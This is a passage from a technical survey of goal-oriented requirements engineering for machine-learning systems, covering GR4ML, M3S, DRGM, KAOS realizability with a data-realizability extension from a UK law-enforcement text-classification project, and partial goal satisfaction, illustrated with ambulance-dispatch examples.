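The learning task, which is what a learned component should learn to output, has to be chosen before its metric. For example, a company that wants to lose fewer customers could train a model to classify customers as likely to stay or leave, to estimate how long each one will stay, or to group customers with similar habits. Each task needs different data and a different metric, and the goal does not determine which task to pick. In *From Business Problems to AI Solutions*, Trabelsi, Benzarti and colleagues (2026) argue that this step differs from ordinary refinement. The subgoals in a KAOS model still refer to parts of the stakeholders' problem, such as ambulances and incidents, but a term like "classification" has no counterpart in their description of it.

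Trabelsi and colleagues compared 18 published approaches to this step. Most list a learning task or an algorithm among their outputs, but only four give even partial guidance on how to choose it. One of the four, SmartML, picks a suitable classifier for a given dataset but cannot determine whether classification is the right task. Another, GR4ML, is a goal-oriented framework from the University of Toronto.

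### From the goal to a question

A GR4ML model has three linked parts, called views. Business analysts usually lead work on the business view, which records who needs the analysis and why. Data scientists lead the analytics design view, which covers algorithms, and data engineers lead the data preparation view.

In the business view, analysts refine a strategic goal into the decisions that serve it, and each decision into questions the decision-maker needs to answer. An "insight" is the pattern or model that answers a question. In a banking example from the University of Toronto, a case worker has to process credit applications, which requires a decision on each one. The question is how risky the application is, and the insight is a model that labels each applicant's risk as high or low.

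The strategic goal for the hypothetical ambulance predictor is for an ambulance to intervene within 14 minutes of the call. An indicator measures how often this happens. The decision is which ambulance to send, and the question is how many minutes each available ambulance will take to reach the incident.

The University of Toronto lists further attributes that a team using GR4ML specifies for the question and the insight. The question's topic is driving time, its tense is the future, and its frequency is once per call. Because the tense is the future, the model may use only what the control room knows before the journey begins. For the insight, the team has to state the inputs, the output, how often the service will use and update the model, and the period of data from which the model will learn. If the team chooses a period of two years, it assumes that journeys from 23 months ago still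 help predict driving times today.

Changing what a model predicts can change the software's decision. Suppose ambulance A has to cross a railway. It needs 8 minutes if the crossing is open and 12 if it is closed, which happens one time in four, so its average is 9 minutes. Ambulance B always needs 10. A model trained to predict minutes with the mean squared error would ideally predict 9 for A and 10 for B, and the software would send A. One time in four, A would miss the 11-minute limit. A model trained to predict the probability of arriving within 11 minutes would ideally predict 75% for A and 100% for B, and the software would send B.

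GR4ML can represent both questions, but its categories do not help the team choose between them because both call for a prediction. Trabelsi and colleagues report that industrial validation of GR4ML showed that the transition from the business view to the analytics design view remains underspecified.

### From the question to an algorithm and a dataset

The analytics design view starts with an analytics goal, which is to predict a value, describe a dataset or prescribe the best of several options. Analysts derive the type of goal from the insight. They then add softgoals, such as interpretability, and algorithms that could achieve the analytics goal. Influence links record how each algorithm affects each softgoal.

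The ambulance service needs a prediction goal. Candidate algorithms for this goal might be linear regression, which is easy to inspect, and a large collection of decision trees, which may capture irregular traffic better. Speed is a softgoal too, because the software must compare all available ambulances while a caller waits. The team also needs a metric with a threshold, such as the 95% criterion for journeys predicted to take at most 11 minutes.

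The data preparation view shows how raw tables become a training set. For the predictor, the team would join the incident log to vehicle locations, weather records and the times when crews pressed their status buttons. It would subtract departure times from arrival times to obtain the labels, then remove journeys with missing or out-of-order button presses. If crews forget the buttons mainly on busy nights, this cleaning will bias the training set by leaving few journeys from those nights.

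GR4ML names the links between its views "generates", "performs" and "is required for". Each link in the ambulance model commits the team to a statement that could be false:

| Link | What the team commits to |
|---|---|
| Strategic goal to decision | Ambulances arrive late partly because the service sends the wrong ones, and not only because it has too few |
| Decision to question | Driving times are what the software needs to choose well |
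| Question to insight | A prediction from past journeys can answer the question before the ambulance leaves |
| Prediction goal *generates* insight | A model that reaches the 95% threshold is good enough for dispatch |
| Algorithm *performs* prediction goal | The algorithm can reach the threshold on the available data and respond in time |
| Dataset *is required for* prediction goal | The cleaned journeys contain the right inputs and labels, and resemble future journeys |

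In KAOS, such statements would be domain assumptions or would be proved. GR4ML's main elements don't include domain assumptions, and it doesn't require proof for its links, so a team has to record and test the statements itself.

Under the University of Toronto's method, teams can work from the top down, start from the data, or start from both ends. The Brazilian project that classified citizens' proposals shows why this flexibility matters. As Ferreira and colleagues reconstruct it, the team first used a program to group similar proposals into topics without predefined categories. It next seeded the program with terms from the government taxonomy, and only then trained a classifier. In GR4ML's terms, the team moved from a description goal to a prediction goal. No requirements document recorded the change, and a model drawn at the start would have contained the wrong task.

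### A healthcare project with a hidden answer

In *Using Conceptual Modeling to Drive Machine Learning Solutions Development*, Nalchigar and Yu report a test of GR4ML in healthcare, at an organisation that already had an analytics product. The study deliberately hid the product from the modellers, who worked through GR4ML's three views with the product's team, using prompts such as what a decision-maker needs to know and how often. The modellers arrived at a description of the existing product.

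The sessions also brought up requirements that participants believed they would otherwise have missed. One idea from the business view was that government programmes may fail because they enrol the wrong doctors. Published research supported this idea, but neither the modellers nor the product's team knew that at the time. Participants also said the models helped people in different roles understand one another, and they liked starting from business goals rather than the technology.

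Hiding the product prevented the modellers from copying it, which makes this a better test than asking people whether they like a method. However, the product's team answered the modellers' questions and may have steered them towards the known answer. No second group tried ordinary interviews, so it is unclear how many of the new requirements were due to the goal models. Arriving at the existing product also doesn't show that the product serves its strategic goal.

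Nalchigar and Yu list three weaknesses, all of which would affect the ambulance service:

- **Scoping:** GR4ML has no guidelines for how far a goal model should extend. The ambulance model could stop at arrival times or go on to include patients' survival, hospital capacity and road planning.
- **Prioritising:** The service might want to predict driving times, the number of calls per district and the length of each intervention. The framework does not help it decide which model to build first.
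- **Impact:** A team can't use the goal model to show how much a better predictor would raise the share of calls answered within 14 minutes.

GR4ML also barely covers the repeated attempts in training. *A Goal-Oriented Approach for Modeling Decisions in ML Processes* (Sothilingam and Yu, 2024) proposes adding "sensors", "actuators" and repetition loops to goal models. A sensor supplies evidence for a decision, such as how much each input contributes to the predictions, and an actuator is a setting that developers can change. A loop continues until a stated condition holds. For instance, the ambulance team could adjust the number of decision trees until the predictor reaches the 95% threshold. This loop would sit inside a larger one that starts again when performance drops in use. Sothilingam and Yu illustrate the notation with biscuit baking and fragments of machine-learning projects, but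 they have not yet tested it in a case study.

### Ruling out unsuitable algorithms

*Use of a i\*, extension for Machine Learning* (Barrera, Reina-Reina and colleagues, 2022) extends i\* with rules that limit the choice of algorithm and metric. An analyst can connect a classification goal only to classification algorithms and classification metrics. Barrera and colleagues argue that GR4ML's more general patterns permit errors such as judging a grouping of data by the F-measure, which combines precision and recall and is meant for classification. Quality requirements further narrow the choice of algorithm.

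The analyst fills in the model by asking nine questions, which cover:

1. the problem to solve
2. the time frame for an answer
3. the important data
4. the granularity of the data
5. the metrics and hit rate that would count as success
6. the need for explanations
7. likely changes in the data
8. bias and fairness
9. any other qualities

Barrera and colleagues tried the questions on a project to help diagnose attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 19-channel recordings of electrical activity in the brain, sampled 128 times per second. The analysts split the problem into two classification goals, detecting attention disorder and hyperactivity disorder, and chose accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score (a common form of the F-measure) as metrics. Explanations were essential, while the ability to handle more data was secondary. The filter kept four algorithms: logistic regression,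 k-nearest neighbours, bagging and random forests. It excluded others, such as support vector machines and XGBoost, before anyone trained them. The engineers then decided to develop a new, explainable algorithm because they found too few explainable ones for similar cases.

The filter's reliability depends on its ratings of algorithms, which come from two earlier surveys. Some engineers would dispute that a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, is easy to explain. The answers to the nine questions also did not settle some important matters. The organisation set no threshold for any metric, and the analysts noted a strong bias in the data but added no fairness requirement. They relied on precision, recall and the F1 score alongside accuracy, none of which shows by itself how errors are spread across groups of patients.

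None of the nine questions covers where the labels come from. This omission is serious for ADHD because there is no standard objective test, and the diagnosis can depend on the physician. If the labels are physicians' diagnoses, a model could score well by reproducing the subjectivity that the project was meant to reduce. Bad prediction targets like this are a common problem with proxy objectives.

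The extension doesn't derive the learning task either. The project's answer to the first question already described a classification, and the rules only kept the later choices consistent with it. Barrera and colleagues planned a controlled experiment to measure time, errors and cost, but the ADHD case doesn't compare the extension with any other method.

### Tracing test results back to goals

M3S (Multi-view Modeling Framework for ML Systems) connects a KAOS model to the tests of a trained component. Husen, Washizaki and colleagues designed it for projects that describe one system in several diagrams (*Metamodel-Based Multi-View Modeling Framework for Machine Learning Systems*). In one such project, different people wrote two documents about the same self-driving car. One described the expected driving conditions in general terms, and the other singled out rain as a risk. A data engineer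 could not have told from these documents whether the dataset needed pictures taken in rain.

M3S therefore includes a metamodel, which defines the kinds of elements each diagram may contain and how they relate across diagrams. For example, the value that the project promises its customers must be the same on two planning forms and is the basis for the top goal in KAOS. Analysts break this goal into subgoals until each one at the lowest level corresponds to a single measurable result, such as recall for one type of traffic sign. They assign these lowest-level goals to components in an architecture diagram. A separate safety analysis covers dangerous interactions between the components and can lead to new requirements for the training data or the architecture.

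A later version of the tool fetches the test results of each trained model, marks which KAOS goals the model satisfies or fails, and traces each failure to the related elements in the other diagrams. Its developers used it on a classifier for 43 types of German traffic sign. None of the three trained versions they compared satisfied every goal. They then used a technique that repairs a trained network by concentrating on selected errors, which improved the best version but left some goals unsatisfied.

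The developers suspected from the remaining errors that some test images were too poor to represent the car's intended driving conditions. They considered removing the worst images from the test or fitting better cameras. Removing the images would add the domain assumption that the car's camera never delivers pictures like them. It would not make that assumption true, though a better camera could help to.

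*Evaluation of The Generality of Multi-view Modeling Framework for ML Systems* (2024) compares this work with a second case, a system that supports diagnosis from optical coherence tomography (a type of medical scan). It finds that M3S could handle differences between the two analyses.

Two small experiments have compared M3S with requirements in ordinary language. In the first, three people looked for inconsistencies in M3S diagrams while three others looked for them in a text version. The M3S group found 9 and the text group found 12, but with only three people in each group, this difference is weak evidence about the method. The M3S group justified three-quarters of its findings by comparing elements of the diagrams, whereas the text group relied entirely on experience and intuition. Neither group had a tool for navigating the diagrams, and Husen and colleagues concluded that people needed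 one.

The second experiment had 13 participants in four groups, two with the new tool, M3S, and two without it. Each group had to choose a traffic-sign model and repair it. In the first part, the M3S groups needed about 3 minutes to operate their tool, compared with more than 10 for the others. Only the M3S groups produced models that met every target. The other groups' models misclassified too many 60 km/h signs as 80 km/h signs, although they were better on most other measures. The M3S groups also ran the repair two or three times, so extra attempts may explain part of their success. They were less confident in the repair than the other groups, possibly because the tool hid how it worked.

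### Judging a dataset before training

The Data Requirement Goal Model (DRGM) focuses on the last link in GR4ML, from a dataset to the task that needs it. *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems* (Yamani, AlAmoudi et al., 2025) presents it as a guide for people with little experience of machine learning. KAOS also has a data-elicitation extension.

DRGM treats the qualities of data as softgoals in four groups: quantity, quality, management and ethics. The quality group includes completeness, accuracy, freshness and how well the data represent the people or conditions of interest. Tasks such as filling in missing values contribute to these softgoals. The user follows two flowcharts to adjust the importance of each softgoal. Balance between classes matters more for classification than for regression, privacy more for health records than for public data, and freshness more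 for a model that needs regular updates.

Two of the qualities have numerical scales. When the task is to predict a number from tabular data, the worst acceptable dataset size is 5 examples per input feature, the threshold is 10 and the target is 100. If the ambulance predictor has six features (two coordinates each for the ambulance and the incident, plus the hour and the weather), these rules give 30, 60 and 600 journeys. A dataset of 1,000 journeys would exceed the target even if none took place in snow. The rules come partly from practitioners' advice, and Yamani and colleagues acknowledge that no proven rule gives the required amount of data in advance.

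The user then scores each dataset on the lowest elements of the model, and weighted links carry the scores upwards to a total between 0 and 100. Yamani and colleagues propose a minimum of 70. If several datasets pass, the user chooses the highest-scoring one. If none does, the user has to process the data further, combine datasets or find another one.

Yamani and colleagues tried DRGM on two earlier projects. The first aimed to diagnose anaemia from fingertip videos and sort people into four classes of severity. The researchers' plan for a representative group of 100 participants scored well, but they recruited only 80, with too few men, people with fair skin and people with moderate or severe anaemia. Even after they reduced the number of healthy participants, the classes were in the ratio 3:5:12:40. The project, which came to a halt, had low recall and poor accuracy for people with fair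 skin, and DRGM identified the weaknesses behind both.

The size rule was less informative here. Yamani and colleagues set the threshold at 40, which is 10 for each of the four classes. The dataset passed, although the ratio implies at most four people in the smallest class. Their own table also sets a minimum of 10 examples per feature. If each combination of the videos' four lights and three colour channels was a separate feature, there were 12 features and the threshold should have been 120.

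The second project forecast hourly sunlight for solar power in Saudi Arabia. Two years of measurements were enough for one city, but not for Najran, where several months were missing and the two years included unusual precipitation. The rule's threshold for seasonal data is two years, so record length alone could not distinguish the good dataset from the bad one. A person had to judge whether those years represented the local climate.

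Yamani and colleagues report that the scores agreed with the outcomes of both projects, but they knew those outcomes, and users have to score several elements by judgement. A stronger test would be to have people score datasets before anyone trains a model on them, then check whether a total of 70 separates successes from failures.

### Checked links and drawn links

The four approaches start in different places and leave different parts of the argument without evidence:

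| Approach | Starting point | Treatment of data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR4ML | An organisation's strategic goals | A separate view of tables and preparation steps | Healthcare case with a hidden product; participants' opinions |
| i\* extension | Nine questions about the problem | A dataset element with attributes such as time resolution | ADHD project; no comparison group |
| M3S | The value promised to customers | Data sources on a planning form; test results linked to goals | Cases on traffic signs and medical scans; experiments with 6 and 13 people |
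| DRGM | A general list of data qualities | A score from 0 to 100 for each dataset | Two earlier projects with known outcomes |

Some links can be checked automatically. The rules of the i* extension exclude metrics that do not suit the type of task, and the M3S tool blocks connections that its metamodel does not allow. Both checks cover only the form of a link, so a link can pass and still be wrong. For example, precision is a valid metric for classifying ADHD even if a more precise model would not help any patient.

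Measurements support other links. M3S compares each lowest-level goal in the KAOS model with a test result, and DRGM compares a dataset's size and balance with numerical thresholds. Yamani and colleagues also describe a method by Ishikawa and Matsuno that marks each goal's feasibility as unknown until an experiment validates or refutes it.

The links near the top of a goal model are usually drawn but not tested. When M3S traces a failed test to a business goal, the result is meaningful only if the refinement between them is correct. In the second M3S experiment, one group of practitioners spent much of its discussion on whether the goal model's logic held. None of the four evaluations measured whether a better metric led to a better result for the stakeholders.

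An ambulance service could test one of these links without training a better model. It could replay 1,000 past calls and compare the ambulance its table of typical speeds would have sent with the one that would have been fastest. If they are the same for 970 calls, even a perfect predictor of driving times could change the choice for only 30. Ignoring effects on later calls, such a predictor could raise the share of ambulances that arrive in time by at most 3 percentage points. Buying another ambulance might then help more.

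## When a goal can be assigned to a learned component

In KAOS, analysts can assign a goal to a party only if that party can achieve it with what it can observe and control. Assigning a goal to a learned component also requires suitable labelled data and training that produces a model that performs well enough. A project with a law enforcement agency in the United Kingdom tested how KAOS handles these extra conditions.

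### Realizability in classical KAOS

Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, gave realizability a formal definition in 2002. They describe a responsible party by the variables it monitors (can observe) and the variables it controls (can set). The party follows a rule that determines the next values of its controlled variables from everything it has observed and done so far. A goal G is realizable by party p if there is a rule for which

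RUN(p) = HIST(G)

HIST(G) is the set of system histories that satisfy the goal, and RUN(p) is the set of histories that can occur when p follows the rule.

One of their examples is the controller of a mine pump, which monitors a high-water signal and controls the pump's switch. The goal "turn the switch on when the signal is on" is realizable by the controller. "Turn the switch on when the water is high" is not, because the controller cannot observe the water level. Leaving the switch on all the time would satisfy this goal, but the equals sign in the definition rules that out. The goal allows the switch to be off when the water is low, so a controller that never turns it off is more restrictive than the goal.

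Letier and van Lamsweerde proved that a goal is unrealizable by a party exactly when at least one of five conditions holds:

1. **The party can't observe something the goal depends on.** Ambulance dispatching software can't observe where an incident really is.
2. **The party can't control something the goal constrains.** Crews mobilise ambulances, and the software can only send them orders.
3. **The goal depends on the future.** For example, a railway gate should be open whenever no train will reach the crossing within a certain time.
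4. **Outside events can make the goal impossible.** There may be no free ambulance within 11 minutes of the incident.
5. **The goal has no deadline.** The party could put it off forever without ever violating it.

The dispatching software cannot realize the London goal of mobilising a suitable ambulance within 3 minutes, for the first, second and fourth reasons. Letier and van Lamsweerde resolve them one at a time. A control assistant records the incident on a form, which the software can read. The software issues an allocation order, and the crew acts on it. A separate goal requires a free ambulance within 11 minutes of every location at all times. Finally, the software uses records of the ambulances' locations and availability in place of the real values. The software's remaining goal refers only to forms, records and orders, which it can read or write. Each of these steps creates a duty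 for someone else, such as keeping the records accurate.

### Why learned components need more

The classical definition requires only that a suitable rule exists. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) similarly defines realizability as the existence of a strategy that enforces the goal, and treats computing such a strategy as a separate problem, called synthesis. For the pump controller, the two problems are almost the same because a programmer can derive the rule directly from the goal. But developers of a pedestrian detector have to approximate such a rule through training, and the result depends on their examples.

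Bennaceur and colleagues demonstrated this dependence with their simulated self-braking car, which at first failed to brake for children. After they trained its detector further on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians, the collision rate in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather. When they instead used only 50 labelled failures, the detector's confidence rose by less than 5% and the failures remained. The two sets came from different sources, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. However, the detector could observe and control the same variables in both cases, so the classical test would give the same result for both.

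The argument for the hypothetical ambulance predictor requires T̂ ≤ 11 exactly when the journey will take at most 11 minutes. This depends on the future, so by the third condition no party can realize it. The service has to adopt a weaker goal, such as that 95% of the journeys predicted to take at most 11 minutes do so. Only an experiment with data can establish whether a model can meet this goal, so *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* places data audits and baseline experiments in the feasibility analysis, before a project makes commitments.

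KAOS analysts also use realizability to decide when to stop refining goals, which beginners can find hard to judge. Batista, Lima and Conte (2024), in *Teaching Requirements Engineering for AI*, asked 34 students to apply KAOS to a short description of an AI-based system. Thirty did so correctly or with minor mistakes, but some complained that they had no clear criterion for when to stop. Of these 30, 28 identified data sources, 22 explained how the data would be labelled and only 15 specified the features the model would use. A learned component can observe only its features, so the other 15 had not provided enough information to apply even the classical test.

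### A suspect-prioritisation tool

*Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems* (Alrajeh, Nowack and colleagues, 2026) describes a collaboration between universities and a UK law enforcement agency that began in late 2020. The agency's investigators have more material on online sexual offences against children than they can examine. The team used KAOS to design a tool that analyses text, such as chat logs and forum posts, and helps investigators decide which suspects to prioritise.

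Psychologists interviewed 11 investigators but, for security reasons, could keep only summary notes. Two researchers independently derived goals from the notes. They agreed on 429 goals and had to discuss another 474. After duplicates were removed, 557 goals remained.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Unique goals | 557 |
| Functional goals among them | 499 |
| Functional goals classed as environment assumptions | 203 |
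| Functional goals left to discuss | 296 |
| Software requirements in scope for the prototype | 30 |
| Assigned to learned models | 15 |
| Assigned to ordinary software | 13 |
| Assigned to investigators | 2 |

One environment assumption from the interviews was that investigators would give feedback to improve the tool's predictions. Learned models were assigned 15 of the 557 goals, less than 3%, even though machine learning was the reason for the project. In the goal model, much of what investigators wanted depended on people, ordinary software or later work.

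The team assigned a goal to a model only if the goal was clearly stated, the text contained observable signs of what the goal referred to, and the team had labelled examples of those signs. Goals that lacked either the signs or the examples, or that demanded high precision because of legal thresholds, went to people or ordinary software. All assignments to models were provisional. When a model performed poorly, the team reconsidered the assignment, changed the labels or revised the goal.

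### From goals to data labels

Alrajeh and colleagues extended KAOS with a process they call data elicitation, in which they find out which data are available, assess their quality and label them. They did this while still refining the goals, because each activity affected the other.

The agency supplied 339 cases, totalling 5,089 pages of text. Psychologists and linguists labelled passages using codebooks, which define each label (or "code") and describe how to recognise it. The behavioural codebook grew from 351 to 636 codes and the linguistic one from 56 to 173. Whenever the team split or merged codes, they had to revisit passages they had already labelled. The team ended up with 88,976 behavioural and 110,922 linguistic examples.

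The team then had to connect these codes to the goals. A KAOS object model defines the things that goals mention, which in this project included suspects, cases and offences. Analysts normally define these from interviews and documents. But the investigators used terms such as "high harm" in different ways, and a machine-learning model can't learn a term without examples. The team therefore specified which codes would represent each object. For the offence of producing abuse material, the object model requires two codes together, one for an image that contains a child and one for an image that depicts sexual activity.

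When an object had no matching code, the team extended the codebook, requested more data or changed the goal. The team also had to find the right level of detail for the goals, because very specific goals left too few positive examples for training and very broad ones produced mixed datasets that were hard to learn from. Merging related codes gave the models more examples, and splitting long passages made the labels easier to learn.

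The final mapping linked 106 behavioural codes and combinations of 59 linguistic codes to 30 objects. The remaining 83% of behavioural codes and 66% of linguistic codes had no link to the goals in scope. Alrajeh and colleagues acknowledge that they spread their early labelling effort across many codes and later concentrated on those needed for the goals. A team that maps goals to labels sooner could avoid some of this work, although the early exploration also helped clarify the investigators' vague terms.

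The mapping from labelled text to real offences is a domain assumption. A person may boast about an offence that never happened, or commit one without writing about it. Agreement among annotators makes the labels more consistent but doesn't establish that the labelled text corresponds to real offences. A model could reproduce every label correctly and still mislead investigators about a suspect.

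### Performance guarantees in place of postconditions

In classical KAOS, the last step turns a goal into conditions on operations. Letier and van Lamsweerde do this for a mine pump in *Deriving Operational Software Specifications from System Goals*. "Switch pump on" changes the switch from off to on, and the controller must perform it whenever the high-water signal is on and the switch is off. The controller must not perform "switch pump off" while the signal is on. Together, these conditions entail the goal that the switch is on in the next state after the signal comes on, and a program can check the proof.

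The output of a text classifier cannot come with such a proof. Alrajeh and colleagues therefore describe its operation in three parts:

| Part | Content for a text classifier | Classical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Input condition | The model receives a text segment | Precondition or trigger |
| Inference | M(x) ↦ P(feature \| x), a number from 0 to 1 | Change from one state to the next |
| Performance guarantee | For example, precision of at least 0.75 and recall of at least 0.85 | Postcondition |

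The inference line means the model M takes a segment x and returns the estimated probability that x contains the feature. Recall is the share of feature-containing segments that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged segments that contain the feature.

A postcondition must hold every time the operation runs, but a performance guarantee applies to a collection of segments as a whole. Like any accuracy target, it does not specify which segments the model will get wrong. Working out how well the higher-level goals are satisfied therefore requires probabilistic calculations.

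The three parts also omit the probability cut-off chosen for flagging segments, such as 0.5. Lowering the cut-off never reduces recall, but it usually reduces precision. The guarantee applies only to the cut-off used in the test, so the specification should include it too. Bennaceur and colleagues already include decision thresholds in S for their self-braking car.

### Which models would pass

The prototype included 15 models based on BERT, a language model that developers can adapt to tasks such as classification. It also included 10 models that use inductive logic programming (ILP), which learns logical rules from examples and can use background knowledge. Where both types could serve the same goal, the team recorded them as alternatives in an OR-refinement.

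Alrajeh and colleagues give results for six models, two for each of three features. The table below compares these results with example thresholds of 0.75 for precision and 0.85 for recall. The thresholds illustrate the format of a guarantee, so the last column is not the project's own assessment of the models.

| Feature | Labelled examples | Model | Precision | Recall | Meets both thresholds? |
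|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 957 | BERT | 0.92 | 0.94 | Yes |
| 1 | 957 | ILP | 0.77 | 0.75 | No, recall too low |
| 2 | 664 | BERT | 0.80 | 0.78 | No, recall too low |
| 2 | 664 | ILP | 0.68 | 0.70 | No, both too low |
| 3 | 72 | BERT | 0.62 | 1.00 | No, precision too low |
| 3 | 72 | ILP | 0.83 | 1.00 | Yes |

With these thresholds, the team could assign the goals for features 1 and 3 to a model but would have to reconsider the goal for feature 2. Feature 2 had nine times as many examples as feature 3, so the number of labels alone does not determine whether a goal is realizable. The type of model also matters, since ILP meets the thresholds for feature 3 and BERT does not.

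The BERT model for feature 3 also shows why a guarantee needs both recall and precision. It finds every relevant segment, but so would a model that flagged all its input text. A minimum precision rules out such a model, much as the equals sign in the classical definition rules out a pump controller that never turns the pump off.

Combining precision and recall into one F1 score can hide how models differ in their errors. The BERT models for features 2 and 3 have similar F1 scores, 0.79 and 0.77, but the feature 2 model misses too much and the feature 3 model raises too many false alarms. The team considered missed material riskier than false alarms and recorded a preference for recall as a softgoal. An investigator with that preference might choose the feature 3 model despite its lower F1 score.

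The perfect recall for feature 3 may also be weaker evidence than it looks. Alrajeh and colleagues do not report the size of the test set. If they set aside a fifth of the 72 examples, the test contained 14 relevant segments. A model with a true recall of 0.85 would have about a 10% chance (0.85¹⁴) of finding all 14. The test would need at least 19 relevant segments to bring this chance below 5%.

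Precision has a different weakness, because it depends on how common the feature is. Suppose a test set has 100 segments with the feature and 100 without it. A model that finds 94 of the first group and wrongly flags 8 of the second has a precision of 94 / 102 ≈ 0.92 and a recall of 0.94, the same as the best model in the table. If only 100 of 10,000 segments contain the feature in use, a model with the same error rates again finds 94 but wrongly flags 792 others. Its recall is still 0.94, but its precision falls to 94 / 886 ≈ 0.11. The guarantee therefore relies on the domain assumption that the feature is about as common in the agency's future material as in the test data.

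### Duties left to investigators

In the KAOS model, the tool's predictions are advice. Investigators must check them, and nobody acts on one until a person has approved it. A data protection officer must approve each dataset before the team uses it for training or deployment. These rules are assumptions about what people will do, so the agency has to make sure that investigators have time to check predictions properly.

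Human approval protects much better against false alarms than against missed material. An investigator can reject a flagged segment after reading it, but a segment the model misses may never be noticed. The agency therefore has good reason to prefer recall, and it should also regularly check a sample of the unflagged text.

The model also assigns investigators part of the responsibility for fairness. They are supposed to flag biased or unfair outcomes, which the team then uses in retraining. Alrajeh and colleagues saw no explicit unfairness in the manual labelling, but they do not report error rates for different groups of people. An investigator who reviews one case at a time can't see whether the tool makes more mistakes about one group than another. The investigator therefore can't realize this goal under the first condition of the classical test, unless someone also supplies figures for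 many cases, including missed ones.

### Proposed changes to KAOS

Alrajeh and colleagues conclude that KAOS has no explicit place for data. Analysts using the classical method can refine goals and define objects without checking what the datasets contain, and they expect operations to guarantee the goal. The proposed extensions would:

- link each lowest-level goal to the datasets and labels it needs
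- add a data model that records label sets and indicators of quality, such as coverage and balance
- introduce "data realizability", which describes whether assigning a goal to a learned component is feasible given the available data, the quality of the labels and how learnable the target is
- allow an operation to satisfy its goal partially, with measures such as recall as evidence

One could object that KAOS already handles imperfect observation. The autopilot of a landing aircraft can't directly observe whether the wheels are turning, so Letier and van Lamsweerde introduce a wheel sensor, with the accuracy goal that its signal must be on exactly when the wheels are turning. They also mention accuracy goals with tolerances. Analysts could treat a text classifier as another sensor, with minimum precision and recall as its tolerances.

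This would work as a notation and make the assumption about the classifier explicit. But an engineer can choose a wheel sensor from a catalogue that lists its accuracy, whereas the accuracy of a classifier for a new feature is unknown until someone has labelled data, trained a model and tested it. Data realizability would therefore have to be relative to a dataset, a training method, a set of thresholds and the conditions of use, and changing any of them could reverse the result. Ishikawa and Matsuno's feasibility labels, described by Yamani and colleagues, could record whether an assignment is still untested. Alrajeh and colleagues leave the formal definition of data realizability to future work.

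The evidence for these extensions comes from one project on one type of crime, with investigators from three teams in the same agency. Outsiders cannot examine the datasets or the trained models because they are confidential. Alrajeh and colleagues did not compare KAOS with another method, so it is unclear whether ordinary interviews and early experiments would have revealed the same problems with the data. They also write that their approach improved interpretability and stakeholders' confidence, but they report no measurements of either. The prototype was built to help investigators find the right suspects sooner, but the published results only show how well individual models recognise features in text.

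## How far a goal is satisfied

A performance guarantee covers only the learned component, so a team also has to calculate how the component's errors affect goals higher in the model, such as ambulances arriving within 14 minutes. It first needs to know which of three things it means by "partly satisfied":

- A system satisfies a softgoal to a degree. One dispatch policy may share work among the crews more fairly than another, but no sharp line separates fair from unfair.
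- A system satisfies some goals with a certain probability. An ambulance either arrives within 14 minutes or does not, and it might do so for 89% of calls.
- The probability can itself be uncertain. An estimate of 89% from 100 past calls is much less certain than one from 10,000.

More test data would make the 89% figure more certain, but only changing the service would raise it. Neither would settle how fair a policy has to be.

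Van Lamsweerde, in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, calls goals that are clearly either met or not met "behavioural" and contrasts them with softgoals, which express preferences among alternatives. This distinction differs from the one between functional and non-functional requirements. For example, most engineers would call confidentiality non-functional, but it is a behavioural goal because a single disclosure of sensitive information violates it.

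### Quality variables and objective functions

KAOS originally treated goals as either satisfied or not. Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering* (2004), added two kinds of annotation. A quality variable is a quantity that varies from case to case, such as the response time for each reported incident. An objective function is a figure calculated from that variable which the organisation wants to raise or lower, usually with a target. Their ambulance goal has two:

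| Objective function | Current value | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses within 8 minutes | 35% | 50% |
| Share of responses within 14 minutes | 80% | 95% |

The targets come from British government standards. A different objective function could favour a different design. For example, nine responses of 8 minutes and one of 30 have a lower average (10.2 minutes) than ten responses of 13 minutes, but only the first group includes a late ambulance.

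Analysts also have to specify which cases they are counting. In a second example, an alarm should sound in a mine if and only if the water is dangerously high. Missed alarms endanger miners, so Letier and van Lamsweerde allow one for every 10,000 times the water reaches that level. False alarms waste working time, so they allow them in one of every 1,000 eight-hour shifts.

Suppose a learned classifier triggers this alarm. It takes a reading every minute and wrongly reports danger once in 100,000 safe readings. A shift has 480 readings, so if the errors are independent, about 0.48% of shifts will have a false alarm, nearly five times the limit. The classifier's developers might still consider its error rate excellent because they measure it per reading rather than per shift.

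### Propagation through a goal model

Letier and van Lamsweerde connect a goal's quality variables to those of its subgoals with refinement equations. For the ambulance goal, one of them is:

response time = mobilisation time + expected driving time + delay on the road

Analysts estimate how the variables at the bottom of the model are distributed, then calculate the distribution for the top goal. Letier and van Lamsweerde compared three designs in this way, with figures they describe as plausible but fictitious:

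| | Paper-based | Automated call taking and allocation | Automated mobilisation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to take a call | 60 s | 50 s | 50 s |
| Mean time to allocate an ambulance | 60 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Mean time to mobilise it | 80 s | 80 s | 50 s |
| Mean time to notice a failed mobilisation | 2 min | 2 min | 4 min |
| Responses within 8 minutes | 30% | 47% | 52% |
| Responses within 14 minutes | 84% | 93% | 95% |

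The most automated design barely meets both targets, assuming the software's information is as reliable as before. When Letier and van Lamsweerde raised three error probabilities from 1 or 2% to between 5 and 10%, the share of responses within 14 minutes fell to 90%. They regard such results as a way to compare designs, not as forecasts.

A simpler scheme, which van Lamsweerde developed with Antoine Cailliau, gives each behavioural goal a single probability. The required degree of satisfaction is the lowest probability that stakeholders accept. The estimated probability takes into account the obstacles that could prevent the goal, and the shortfall between the two is the severity of the violation. Van Lamsweerde gives rules for common structures, where P means "probability of":

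- If a system reaches goal G by satisfying subgoal G1 and then G2, P(G) = P(G1) × P(G2).
- If condition C determines which subgoal applies, P(G) = P(C) × P(G1) + (1 − P(C)) × P(G2).
- If obstacles O1 and O2 together can cause obstacle O, P(O) = P(O1) × P(O2) × P(O | O1, O2). The last term is the probability of O when both are present.
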